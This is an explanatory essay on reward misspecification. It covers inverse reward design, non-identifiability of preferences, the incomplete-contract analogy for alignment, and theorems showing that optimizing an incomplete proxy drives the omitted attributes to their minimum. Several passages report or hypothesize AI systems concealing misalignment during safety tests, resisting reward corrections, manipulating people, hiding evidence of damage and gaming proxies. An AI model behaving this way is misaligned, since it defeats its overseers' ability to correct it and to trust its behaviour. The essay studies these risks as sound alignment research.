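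Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single choice of the best option. A perfectly rational designer who picks one proxy out of ten can give ten possible answers. If she compares them in pairs, she can eventually put all ten in order, and there are 3,628,800 possible orders. The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

$$\mathcal{H}[w] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[w \mid r^*]\big],$$

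where $w$ is Alice's answer, $r^*$ is her true reward, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty. The first term is high when the system cannot predict her answer. The subtracted term is high when she would be answering almost at random even though she knows what she wants, so the system avoids questions of that kind.

The researchers tested this method on simulated flight shopping and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot and cold objects. They measured *regret*, which is how much less true reward a robot gets than the most it could have gotten. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than full inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions lowered it further. The method also reduces the computation needed, because the system can plan for a limited pool of proxies in advance and reuse the results.

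It also partly overcomes the restriction to linear rewards. Although Alice compared only linear reward functions, the system could infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret. If the true reward is not among the candidates, the robot may therefore stop being cautious while it is still wrong.

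The simulated Alice made the same kind of random error that the inference assumed, with the same value of $\beta$, so the experiment could not show what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers also say that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so asking Alice more questions about a map without lava would not teach her robot what weight to give lava.

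### Real people, one environment at a time

The best evidence from human designers comes from Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They wanted to make reward design easier. An engineer usually looks for one reward function that works in every training environment, and fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and her colleagues instead let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and treat each one as evidence about the same true reward. If $\tilde{\theta}_i$ is the proxy written for environment $\tilde{M}_i$, the posterior over the true reward $\theta$ is

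$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i).$$

In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the reward weights for a gridworld with five training maps. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. All of them tried both writing a separate reward for each training environment and writing one reward for all the environments. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use.

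The gridworld study also tested inverse reward design directly. When the researchers applied it to the single reward that people had written for all the maps, regret fell, though separate rewards for each map still did better. So inverse reward design can help with proxies that real people write. But the researchers showed participants the desired route and asked them to reproduce it. Participants didn't have to decide what the robot should do, which left little room for an oversight like Alice's with the lava.

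Further experiments showed when separate rewards help. With five relevant types of terrain, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of them. It largely disappeared when each map contained two, because the trade-offs were trivial. The same happened when each map contained all five, because people had to set every weight on every map. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

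Multiplying the probabilities for separate proxies assumes that the designer's mistakes in one environment are independent of those in the others. In the earlier grass example, a single proxy that sent the robot round the lawn made it about 8 times as likely that Alice minds the grass as that she doesn't. Five such proxies would raise the odds to more than 30,000 to 1. If she had made the same mistake five times, for instance by copying numbers from one map to the next, the robot would be almost certain that she minds the grass when she doesn't.

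### Meeting new terrain in batches

Both of these methods use the average reward under the posterior rather than planning for the worst case. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Panagiotis Liampas combined the questions with cautious planning and addressed the problem of features missing from training. His robot groups the environments it encounters during use into batches. After each batch, a person answers questions about those environments, and the robot carries the updated posterior into the next batch. The inference can then include lava once the robot has encountered it, but until then the robot has to rely on cautious planning for protection.

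Liampas simulated the person's answers on 12-by-12 grids. With four batches of five environments, the system fully identified the true reward after 30 answers. With larger batches, it needed 10. The earlier active method came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward completely, because a single environment often didn't reveal the effect of every feature. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the system needed about 40 answers.

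Liampas also measured the reward that a robot gives up by being careful, which the Lavaland experiments had not measured. While the robot was still unsure, its cautious routes earned much less than those of a robot that maximized average reward, and it tended to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The gap closed only when a person had answered enough questions for the robot to almost learn the true reward, and by then the incautious robot was also behaving optimally. Until that point, the planning rules he tried could only reduce the loss. Subtracting the variance from the average reward gave a better balance between caution and reward than planning for the worst case.

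### Goals and mistakes look alike

All of these methods assume something about the mistakes designers make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

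For any observed policy and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose Alice always walks round the lawn. She may dislike walking on grass and be good at getting what she wants, or she may love walking on grass and always do the opposite of what would please her. She may also want nothing and walk that way regardless, or want, at every moment, exactly the step she takes. All four explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, however many lawns she meets.

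Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify a person's goals by choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior, as scientists usually do when several explanations fit. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given Alice's policy, a short program can construct the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does. It assigns a reward of 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other, then adds a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than this one. A program for any sensible explanation also becomes a program for its opposite with the addition of two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals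 from their exact reverse.

A sensible explanation is probably also more complicated than the silly ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because any explanation could be short in a contrived one.

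The argument also applies to inverse reward design, because writing a reward function is a kind of behaviour. In the formula for how likely Alice is to write a given proxy, her competence $\beta$ and her true weights $w$ appear only as the product $\beta w$. A designer with $\beta = 5$ and weights $w$ is exactly as likely to write any proxy as a designer with $\beta = -5$ and weights $-w$, who wants the opposite and reliably picks proxies that are bad by her own standards. The robot could not tell the two apart however many more proxies or answers it received. It reaches a sensible conclusion only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is positive.

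Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*. They define which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and they can't come from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Few would object, for example, to assuming that designers usually try to get what they want. It is hard to choose assumptions strong enough to identify a goal but loose enough to allow for real biases. Assuming that errors are purely random is too strict to allow for those biases, while a preference for simplicity is too weak to identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions can meet both requirements, given enough data. They point to work that starts from a model of nearly rational behaviour and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

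More data about behaviour will not settle what the true reward is. Theorists have continued to study how much wrong assumptions distort what a system infers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that adding prior knowledge about the true reward leaves such an analysis largely unchanged.

### Little use so far with language models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026, if any, appear to run inverse reward design on a language model. Some papers cite it as background, including *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying a language model's objectives, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses gridworlds like those in early safety research. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) contrasts inverse reward design with its own problem, in which the designer already knows what the user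 wants and the user has to infer how the designed object works.

Other work uses language models to write reward functions, putting the model in Alice's position. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes characteristic ways these rewards are misspecified and uses diagnostics from training to flag and repair them. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) estimates uncertainty from how consistent a model's proposed rewards are with one another, then skips redundant ones to save simulation time. Both methods aim to produce a better proxy, whereas inverse reward design would use the written reward as evidence to infer what else the person might have meant. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) comes closer to that aim. Its household agents fill in what an instruction leaves out, but they use a few examples of the person's past behaviour as evidence instead of a written reward.

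Applying inverse reward design to a reward written by a language model would require a new account of the designer's mistakes, because the errors would depend on both how the person phrased the request and how the model interpreted it. If *When LLM Reward Design Fails* is right that these errors follow recognizable patterns, an account that treats them as purely random would fit them poorly.

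## Why compare a reward function to an incomplete contract?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a machine's reward function to an incomplete contract. A contract rewards an agent for doing what a principal wants, but it never covers every circumstance, and reward functions fall short for much the same reasons. People can still rely on incomplete contracts because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. When events fall outside a contract's wording, judges decide what it requires, much as a robot using inverse reward design infers the intended objective from the written one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that machines will also need a way to learn and apply unwritten terms. They published the full argument in 2018 and a shorter conference version in 2019.

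### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call the ideal agreement a *complete contingent contract*. It specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and it is enforceable. An agent with such a contract would always do what the principal wanted, because no other action would earn her as much reward. A court could enforce the contract with fines, or other people could criticize an agent who broke it and refuse to deal with her.

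Real contracts are far from complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the contract mentions neither case. They may not have thought of a hurricane, or they may have decided that a clause about it wasn't worth the cost of drafting. They may also leave out something important because no court could verify it, such as how carefully the farmer tended the field. Economists call unverifiable matters like this *non-contractible*.

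Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Alice didn't think of lava. Another engineer might know about a rare hazard but decide that coding for it would take too long. Some goals are like non-contractible terms because no known technique can teach them to a machine. A designer may also deliberately release a system with a rough reward and plan to revise it, just as people who expect to know more later may leave a contract term open and plan to renegotiate it.

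Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want AI researchers to take up the economists' question of how to choose the best incomplete contract.

The economists' answers assume an agent with her own interests, which a machine lacks. But as with Alice's robot, a gap between the written reward and what people want is enough to create a conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system *weakly strategic* if it does as well as it can by its stated reward, even at people's expense, as the boat-racing program did when it circled its targets. A *strongly strategic* system might also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

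In 2018 nobody knew whether strongly strategic systems would exist, and the authors described their ideas about them as speculative. More evidence is now available. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems recognized that they were being tested for safety and sometimes concealed their misalignment.

### When a stronger incentive does harm

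The economic result that applies most directly to existing AI systems concerns agents who do several jobs, some easier to measure than others. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used the example of a teacher. If a school pays her according to test scores, she has a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. They showed that the school may do better by paying her a fixed salary.

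Suppose the teacher has ten hours a week. She spends $q$ of them on test practice, which the school can measure, and $k$ on problem-solving, which it can't. The value to the school is

$$V = 2\sqrt{qk}, \qquad q + k = 10.$$

An even split gives $2\sqrt{25} = 10$, while eight hours of test practice and two of problem-solving give 8. If the school rewards only $q$ and the teacher cares only about the reward, she spends all ten hours on test practice, and the value is 0. With a fixed salary, she would lose nothing by dividing her time evenly, as the school wants.

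But a bonus may also persuade her to work longer, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose she cares about her pupils as well as her pay, and maximizes $bq + 2\sqrt{qk}$, where $b$ is the bonus for each hour of test practice. She works six hours without a bonus and ten with a bonus of 1 or more.

| Bonus per hour | Total hours | Test practice | Problem-solving | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
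| 0 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The small bonus is better than none because the extra hours do more good than the shift away from problem-solving does harm. The large bonus adds no hours and draws her further from problem-solving. In general, a weaker incentive is better when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same time and the agent has some other reason to do the unmeasured work.

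A machine may have no other reason to work on $k$. If it is rewarded only for $q$, it will spend all ten hours on $q$ whether each hour earns 4 points or 0.01, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. Lowering the reward for $q$ helps only if something else in the reward function favours $k$, however crudely.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's own example, a self-driving car, has this structure. Engineers can fairly easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing. Rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder, and any measure of this courtesy will be unreliable. Engineers may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly so that the courtesy measure still affects how the car drives. Sometimes they should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

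Paying for what can be measured can encourage deception as well as neglect. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy described a repair shop that paid its mechanics for each completed repair, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed repairing. The shop could count repairs but couldn't easily check whether a diagnosis was honest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a theorem about the losses that incomplete objectives can cause. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applied Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI alignment, on the grounds that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there. An engineer can read a machine's reward function, whereas a school that offers its teachers a bonus can only guess how they will respond.

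### Ownership and control

If no contract can cover everything, someone must have the authority to decide what the contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued in the 1980s that this authority should come with ownership, and that the owner should be the person who makes the most important decisions that a contract can't specify.

Suppose a bakery earns 60 a week if its manager is careless and 100 if she is careful. For her, the extra effort of being careful is as bad as losing 20 a week, and no contract can define care well enough for a court to enforce it. On a fixed salary, she gains nothing by being careful. If she buys the bakery, she keeps the extra 40, which is worth the effort to her. She and the original owner are then better off by a total of 20 a week, which they can share through the sale price. If the original owner's decisions had mattered more than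 hers, he should have kept the bakery.

For a machine, the equivalent of ownership is a reward based on the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a system that tags photographs on a social network. Besides the accuracy of its tags, its reward might include the size of the network, advertising revenue, recruitment and bad publicity. They point out that when a Google algorithm tagged Black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all these measures because it offended widely shared values. A reward that included those measures would have captured some of the harm, even if nobody had thought to specify that offence in advance.

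Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that complete ownership would mean giving the machine the true human utility function. Nobody can write that function down. Revenue and publicity are proxies too, and would miss any harm that neither reached the press nor drove anyone away. A single tag would also affect revenue so little that the system could hardly learn from it.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" draws three further lessons from economics for strongly strategic machines. One comes from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Suppose Alice asks an employee to find a site for a warehouse. Avoiding a week of research is worth 3 to him, and getting the site he prefers is worth 5. If she leaves the choice to him, he does the research. If she knows enough to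 overrule him half the time, his expected gain falls to 2.5, so he doesn't do the research. Alice might therefore get a better-researched proposal by staying uninformed, since that makes her promise not to interfere believable.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that designers face a trade-off between giving people the information they need to oversee a machine meaningfully and limiting the effect of that information on the machine's performance. They don't recommend staying uninformed about a powerful machine, which would be reckless. They also suggest another reading of the off-switch game, in which a strongly strategic machine might leave the switch alone but keep the human from learning what she needs to know to use it well.

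Another lesson comes from Michael Spence's work on *costly signalling*, which showed that employers can identify able applicants by offering higher wages to those with more education, provided that education is sufficiently easier for able people. Human correction might sort machines in a similar way. A machine whose goals are far from ours loses more, by its own reward, when a person overrules it, so a willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment. Counting the requests would be unreliable, because a misaligned machine could ask only where it expected people to agree with it.

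The third lesson is that the original contract determines how much it costs to change the deal later. Suppose a hotel hires a caterer for a dinner on which she expects to make $500, then decides it would prefer a lunch on which she would make $300. She can insist on the dinner, so the hotel must offer her at least $200 extra to switch. A strongly strategic machine that expected 500 points from its current reward would likewise resist a correction that led it to behave in a way worth only 300 points under that reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to "buy out" such a machine, and should keep this in mind when they write the first reward.

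They note that earlier researchers doubted whether anyone could build powerful systems that wouldn't resist or manipulate such changes. Making the machine uncertain about its reward might help, as it does in the off-switch game.

These economic results suggest where to look for problems, but they provide few methods engineers can use directly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the contract paper mostly a conceptual framework and offers a principal-agent problem that a computer can optimize. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves consider the economics less important than a point economists had to learn from lawyers.

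### The vase and the unwritten terms

Their main example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After deployment, a vase of water appears in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over.

Now suppose the owner hires a person on the same terms. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases, because there were none when she was hired. She walks around the vase anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's *implied terms*, obligations that come from law and custom rather than from the wording. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job. Other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed.

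The same social rules protect her from the principal. She can expect to be responsible for avoiding breakages, but not for finishing the work after the principal has locked her out. Because both parties know that a fairly neutral and predictable process will fill the gaps, they can sign a short contract without anticipating every situation. Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, a summary of a talk by Gillian Hadfield, adds that lawyers deliberately use vague words such as "reasonable" and "best effort", which would be useless without shared standards for applying them.

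Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on rules and norms from outside the reward function. They think programming in a list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether the robot may break the vase depends on the circumstances. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, though the patients may care very much if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

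The machine would therefore need two abilities. It would have to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and it would have to count a predicted condemnation as a loss. The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would score an action $a$ by

$$r(a) - c\,p(a),$$

where $r(a)$ is the designed reward, $p(a)$ is the probability that the community would judge the action wrong, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that the direct route through the vase earns 10, a detour earns 9, and $c$ is 50. In an ordinary office, where the probability of condemnation for breaking the vase might be 90%, the direct route scores $10 - 45 = -35$ and the robot goes around. In the medical emergency that probability might be 1%, while the probability of condemnation for the delay might be 30%. The direct route then scores 9.5 and the detour $-6$, so the robot goes straight ahead.

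This kind of learning could provide evidence that inverse reward design cannot. Alice's proxy contained no evidence about lava, but a robot that could predict that other people would object to driving an expensive robot into lava would have evidence about the missing term.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a separate research programme from learning preferences. A preference belongs to an individual, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern of behaviour in a group. A person may prefer to walk around the vase mainly because she expects disapproval if she doesn't. A system that recorded only her choices might learn that she avoids vases but not why, and so choose the wrong action in the medical emergency.

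### Would a penalty matter to a machine?

The comparison is weakest where it relies on punishment. The person carrying boxes is worse off if she loses her job, but a robot has no career. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes this point about agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law disciplines human agents by making them legally liable for misbehaviour, but software agents differ from human ones. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt likewise argues that conventional rewards and penalties may not work on AI agents, because they are "wired differently" from human beings.

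Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated this objection. They agree that external penalties are hard to transfer to machines, but point out that people also internalize penalties. Adam Smith described how people can view their own conduct as an "impartial spectator" would, and developmental psychologists have found that very young children spontaneously object when someone breaks an arbitrary rule of a game the children have just learned. A designer could build an equivalent into a machine by giving it a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong.

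A machine that avoided only punishment could do as well by breaking the vase and hiding the pieces as by leaving it intact. If the loss depends, as proposed, on how an informed observer would judge the action, hiding the pieces doesn't reduce it. At the talk summarized by Foresight Institute, Hadfield approved of a comparison with a child trying to work out what might upset her mother. Hadfield wanted AI systems to be unsure what might bring a penalty, and therefore cautious.

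The designer still has to build in the penalty. The machine's prediction of what people would condemn also becomes part of its objective, and that prediction can be wrong in the same ways as any other proxy. A system that optimized hard enough might find actions that it predicted the community would accept but that people would actually hate. Implied terms would give the machine more evidence about what people want, but its objective could still be misspecified.

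The group's later work shows how readily learning agents respond to a penalty that does enter their rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a binding transfer of reward, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. If they agree that a defector must pay the other player 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The researchers proved that if everyone can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every stable outcome (subgame-perfect equilibrium) maximizes the agents' total reward. They also tested learning agents in harder games, including one where apples grow only if somebody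 cleans a river and agents can pay each other to clean it. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents almost always matched or exceeded the total reward of a single system trained to control them all. The guarantee can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts, and it doesn't stop the proposer from keeping the whole gain. The researchers also had to design the possible contracts by hand. No agent could break a contract because it directly changed the rewards, but people who want to influence a deployed system usually can't change its rewards this way.

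A different objection concerns whose interests the machine serves. Trouble with human agents usually comes from self-interest, and Kolt reports limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue theirs. But AI agents can still fail their users, for example by using confidential information for marketing. Kolt finds this unsurprising because profit-seeking companies develop the most advanced agents. The designer may have shaped the machine's interests to suit the designer, leaving the user with something like a disloyal employee. The original paper mostly treats the "relevant humans" as a single party, so it is less useful for understanding this conflict.

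### Whose norms?

The sacred vase raises another difficulty, because people disagree both between communities and within them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that no objective can satisfy everyone. They cite results in economics showing that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgments about which values to pursue, which leaves some people's values out. They want the machine to learn to read whatever norms apply where it is, though somebody still has to decide which community's norms those are.

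Kolt and colleagues, who include Gillian Hadfield, look to law for part of the answer. Legal systems have procedures for deciding whose rules apply, and methods, such as balancing tests, for handling conflicts between important values. At least in democracies, they also have a legitimacy that a company's internal guidelines lack. But the procedures don't settle everything, since the relevant law could be that of the place where an AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where its actions affect people. Kolt and colleagues regard compliance with law as a minimum standard for good behaviour, to be combined with other methods.

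*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield also co-authored, applies the contract comparison to large language models. The principal is the developer or user, and the agent is the model. The contract is a pair $(a, r)$, where $a$ is the model's action and $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answering prompt $x$ with response $y$. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to score a language model's outputs. These judgements cover only a small sample of possible conversations, so the contract is incomplete. A model trained to be helpful may, for example, learn to write long answers because the reward model scores them higher.

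The comparison works less well where the paper treats a model's failure to converge on the desired output as an implicit rejection of the contract, because failing to learn isn't much like refusing to sign. The account of gaps doesn't depend on this detail.

They look for remedies in social norms, economics and law. A model that recommends an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol lacks an implied term that any local would know. Norms also change, so a model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional. They take methods from economics for combining the preferences of different groups, so that developers don't have to impose one objective on everyone. Their legal remedies include standardized documentation and *constitutional AI*, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a written set of principles.

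A constitution for a model also has gaps, because it consists of general principles in ordinary language. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers explain a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few brief scenarios, whereas courts have many earlier cases and established methods of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI researchers had hardly explored this kind of ambiguity. The person carrying boxes can consult a lawyer or go to court when she can't tell what her contract requires. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked whether machines would need specialized legal institutions to resolve such doubts, but left the question for later.

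Stańczak and colleagues offer their proposals in a position paper, without experiments to show that the remedies improve a model. They also criticize their own starting point, writing that the comparison to a contract can make alignment look like a straightforward agreement between stakeholders and hide the political conflict over its terms. The comparison also encourages people to treat every gap as missing information that a designer should supply. In schools, hospitals and courts, people are still working out what they value, and they change their minds by arguing with one another. On this view, some terms should stay open so that the people affected can help write them, which would require ways for them to take part as well as better reward functions.

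## When does optimizing an incomplete objective leave people worse off?

Optimizing an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off if the things it omits compete for resources with the things it measures, and if losses in the omitted things can grow large enough to outweigh the gains. For example, the teacher who cared only about her bonus for test practice gave up problem-solving entirely. Stuart Russell had already warned informally that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this danger mathematically and asked when the damage is certain.

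### A budget and a set of floors

In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. For a video site, the attributes might include advertising revenue and the well-being of its users. The *true utility* $U(s)$ measures how good the state is by people's true objective. It rises when any attribute rises while the others stay the same.

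A constraint function $C(s)$ represents the resources that a state $s$ uses, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. The function rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$, the worst value it can take.

The robot receives a proxy $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of those $J$. The others are called *unmentioned attributes*. Starting from a state $s^{(0)}$, the robot changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states, and raises the proxy towards its highest possible value, or without limit if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot's path, so their results apply to any optimization method that eventually succeeds.

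The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), gives an example small enough to work out by hand. People care about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and

$$U = x + y, \qquad 2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Each extra unit of happiness ($x$) or beauty ($y$) takes twice the resources of the one before, so the best state is an even split, with $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a true utility of 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty, the proxy is $x$ alone. The robot then cuts $y$ to 0 to raise $x$ to its maximum, $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, and true utility is also about 4.25.

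### Everything left out ends at its floor

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes what happened to beauty. If the robot's route settles at some state $s^*$, every attribute $k$ left out of the objective is at its lower bound $b_k$ there, so $s^*_k = b_k$.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the robot has settled at a state where some unmentioned attribute $k$ is still above its floor. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, this frees some resources, and because $C$ is continuous, the robot can spend them on raising a mentioned attribute $j$ by some amount $\delta$. The new state,

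$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute, is still possible. The proxy doesn't depend on $k$, so it loses nothing from the cut, and it gains from the rise in $j$. So $s^*$ did not have the highest possible proxy value, and the robot would not have settled there.

The proof assumes that the proxy rises with the attributes it includes, but it never uses the true utility function. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people choose only because it usually correlates with what they want. Suppose they care about $x$ alone but measure $y$, because the two have always risen together. If both draw on the same resources, a robot that maximizes $y$ will reduce $x$ to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy will disappear.

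People aren't always worse off when an attribute falls to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their first theorem as unsurprising and note that the final state may even be optimal. In another of Neth's examples, each level of $x$ uses eight times as much of the available resources as the same level of $y$, and each unit of $x$ is worth half as much, so that $U = x + 2y$ and the constraint is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$. The best possible state has $x = 0$, and a robot told to maximize $y$ alone reaches it.

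### When the loss is guaranteed

Whether people end up worse off depends on where they start and how low the attributes missing from the proxy can fall. The table gives the starting point and the lower limit for the original example, in which the proxy is $x$ and true utility is $x + y$.

| Floor for $y$ | Starting state | True utility at the start | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 |
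| 0 | (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 |
| $-10$ | (3, 3) | 6 | $-5.68$ |
| $-10$ | (2, 2) | 4 | $-5.68$ |

With the floor at 0, a world that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse and one that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better. With the floor at $-10$, both end up far worse. Cutting $y$ from 0 to $-10$ frees only enough resources to raise $x$ by 0.07, but the robot does it anyway because the proxy includes $x$ and not $y$.

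Even the run that ends in a small gain goes too far. If the robot starts at (2, 2) and uses up the spare resources before it cuts anything, it passes through (4, 2), where true utility is 6. From there, every further increase in $x$ lowers true utility. Pushing a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall is called *overoptimization*.

Theorem 2 identifies when a low enough floor guarantees harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *$u$-costly* if every run that takes the proxy to its limit brings true utility down to $u$ or less. They then consider all the states that are affordable and worth at least $u$:

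$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

By the theorem, this set is compact for every $u$ if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever the floor $b_k$ is below $B$.

A set in ordinary space is compact if it contains its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. The first condition holds here because $U$ and $C$ are continuous. The second means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or reach a state worth less than $u$. The floors aren't part of this test, so a state can belong to the set even if a floor rules it out in practice.

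The original example passes the test and shows how the proof works. Take $u = 6$. Among the feasible states worth at least 6, the one with the most happiness is (4, 2). Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. If beauty can fall even slightly below 2, the robot can make the same exchange as in Theorem 1 and raise happiness above 4. Every feasible state with happiness above 4 is worth less than 6, so a robot that keeps improving its proxy must end below 6. The threshold $B$ for $u = 6$ is therefore 2.

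For $u = 4$, the threshold is about $-0.26$. This explains why the two cases with a floor of 0 differ. The world that started with a utility of 6 must lose utility because the floor is below 2, while the world that started with 4 avoids a loss because the floor is above $-0.26$. A utility below $-100$ would be guaranteed only if the floor were below about $-104$.

The paper's abstract describes the result as "arbitrarily low overall utility". The theorem shows that for any loss you name, a world with the same preferences and resources but a low enough floor would have a loss that large. The loss in any given world is still limited, because once the floors are fixed, true utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor, which is 0 in the example.

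*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, gave compactness as the key criterion, although the theorem already contained the condition on the floor. The published paper names both conditions. It still concludes that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true only if the relevant attributes can also fall without limit.

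The theorem also covers worlds that fail the compactness test. Neth gives one in which $x + y \le 5$ and $U = x + 2y$. Exchanging a unit of $x$ for a unit of $y$ always raises $U$ by 1, and people can repeat the exchange forever without running out of resources. A robot told to maximize $y$ therefore only makes them better off, wherever the floors are. But a world that fails the test isn't necessarily safe, because the theorem then guarantees only that at least one incomplete proxy avoids the worst result, and the designer may have chosen another. If the proxy in Neth's example were $x$, every exchange would lower $U$ by 1, and the total loss would depend only on the floor for $y$.

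### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a condition that implies it. They define the *sensitivity* of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1},$$

the utility gained from the last unit of resources spent on that attribute. In the happiness example, a unit of resources spent on $x$ buys about 1.44 units of utility when $x$ is 0 but only 0.09 when $x$ is 4.

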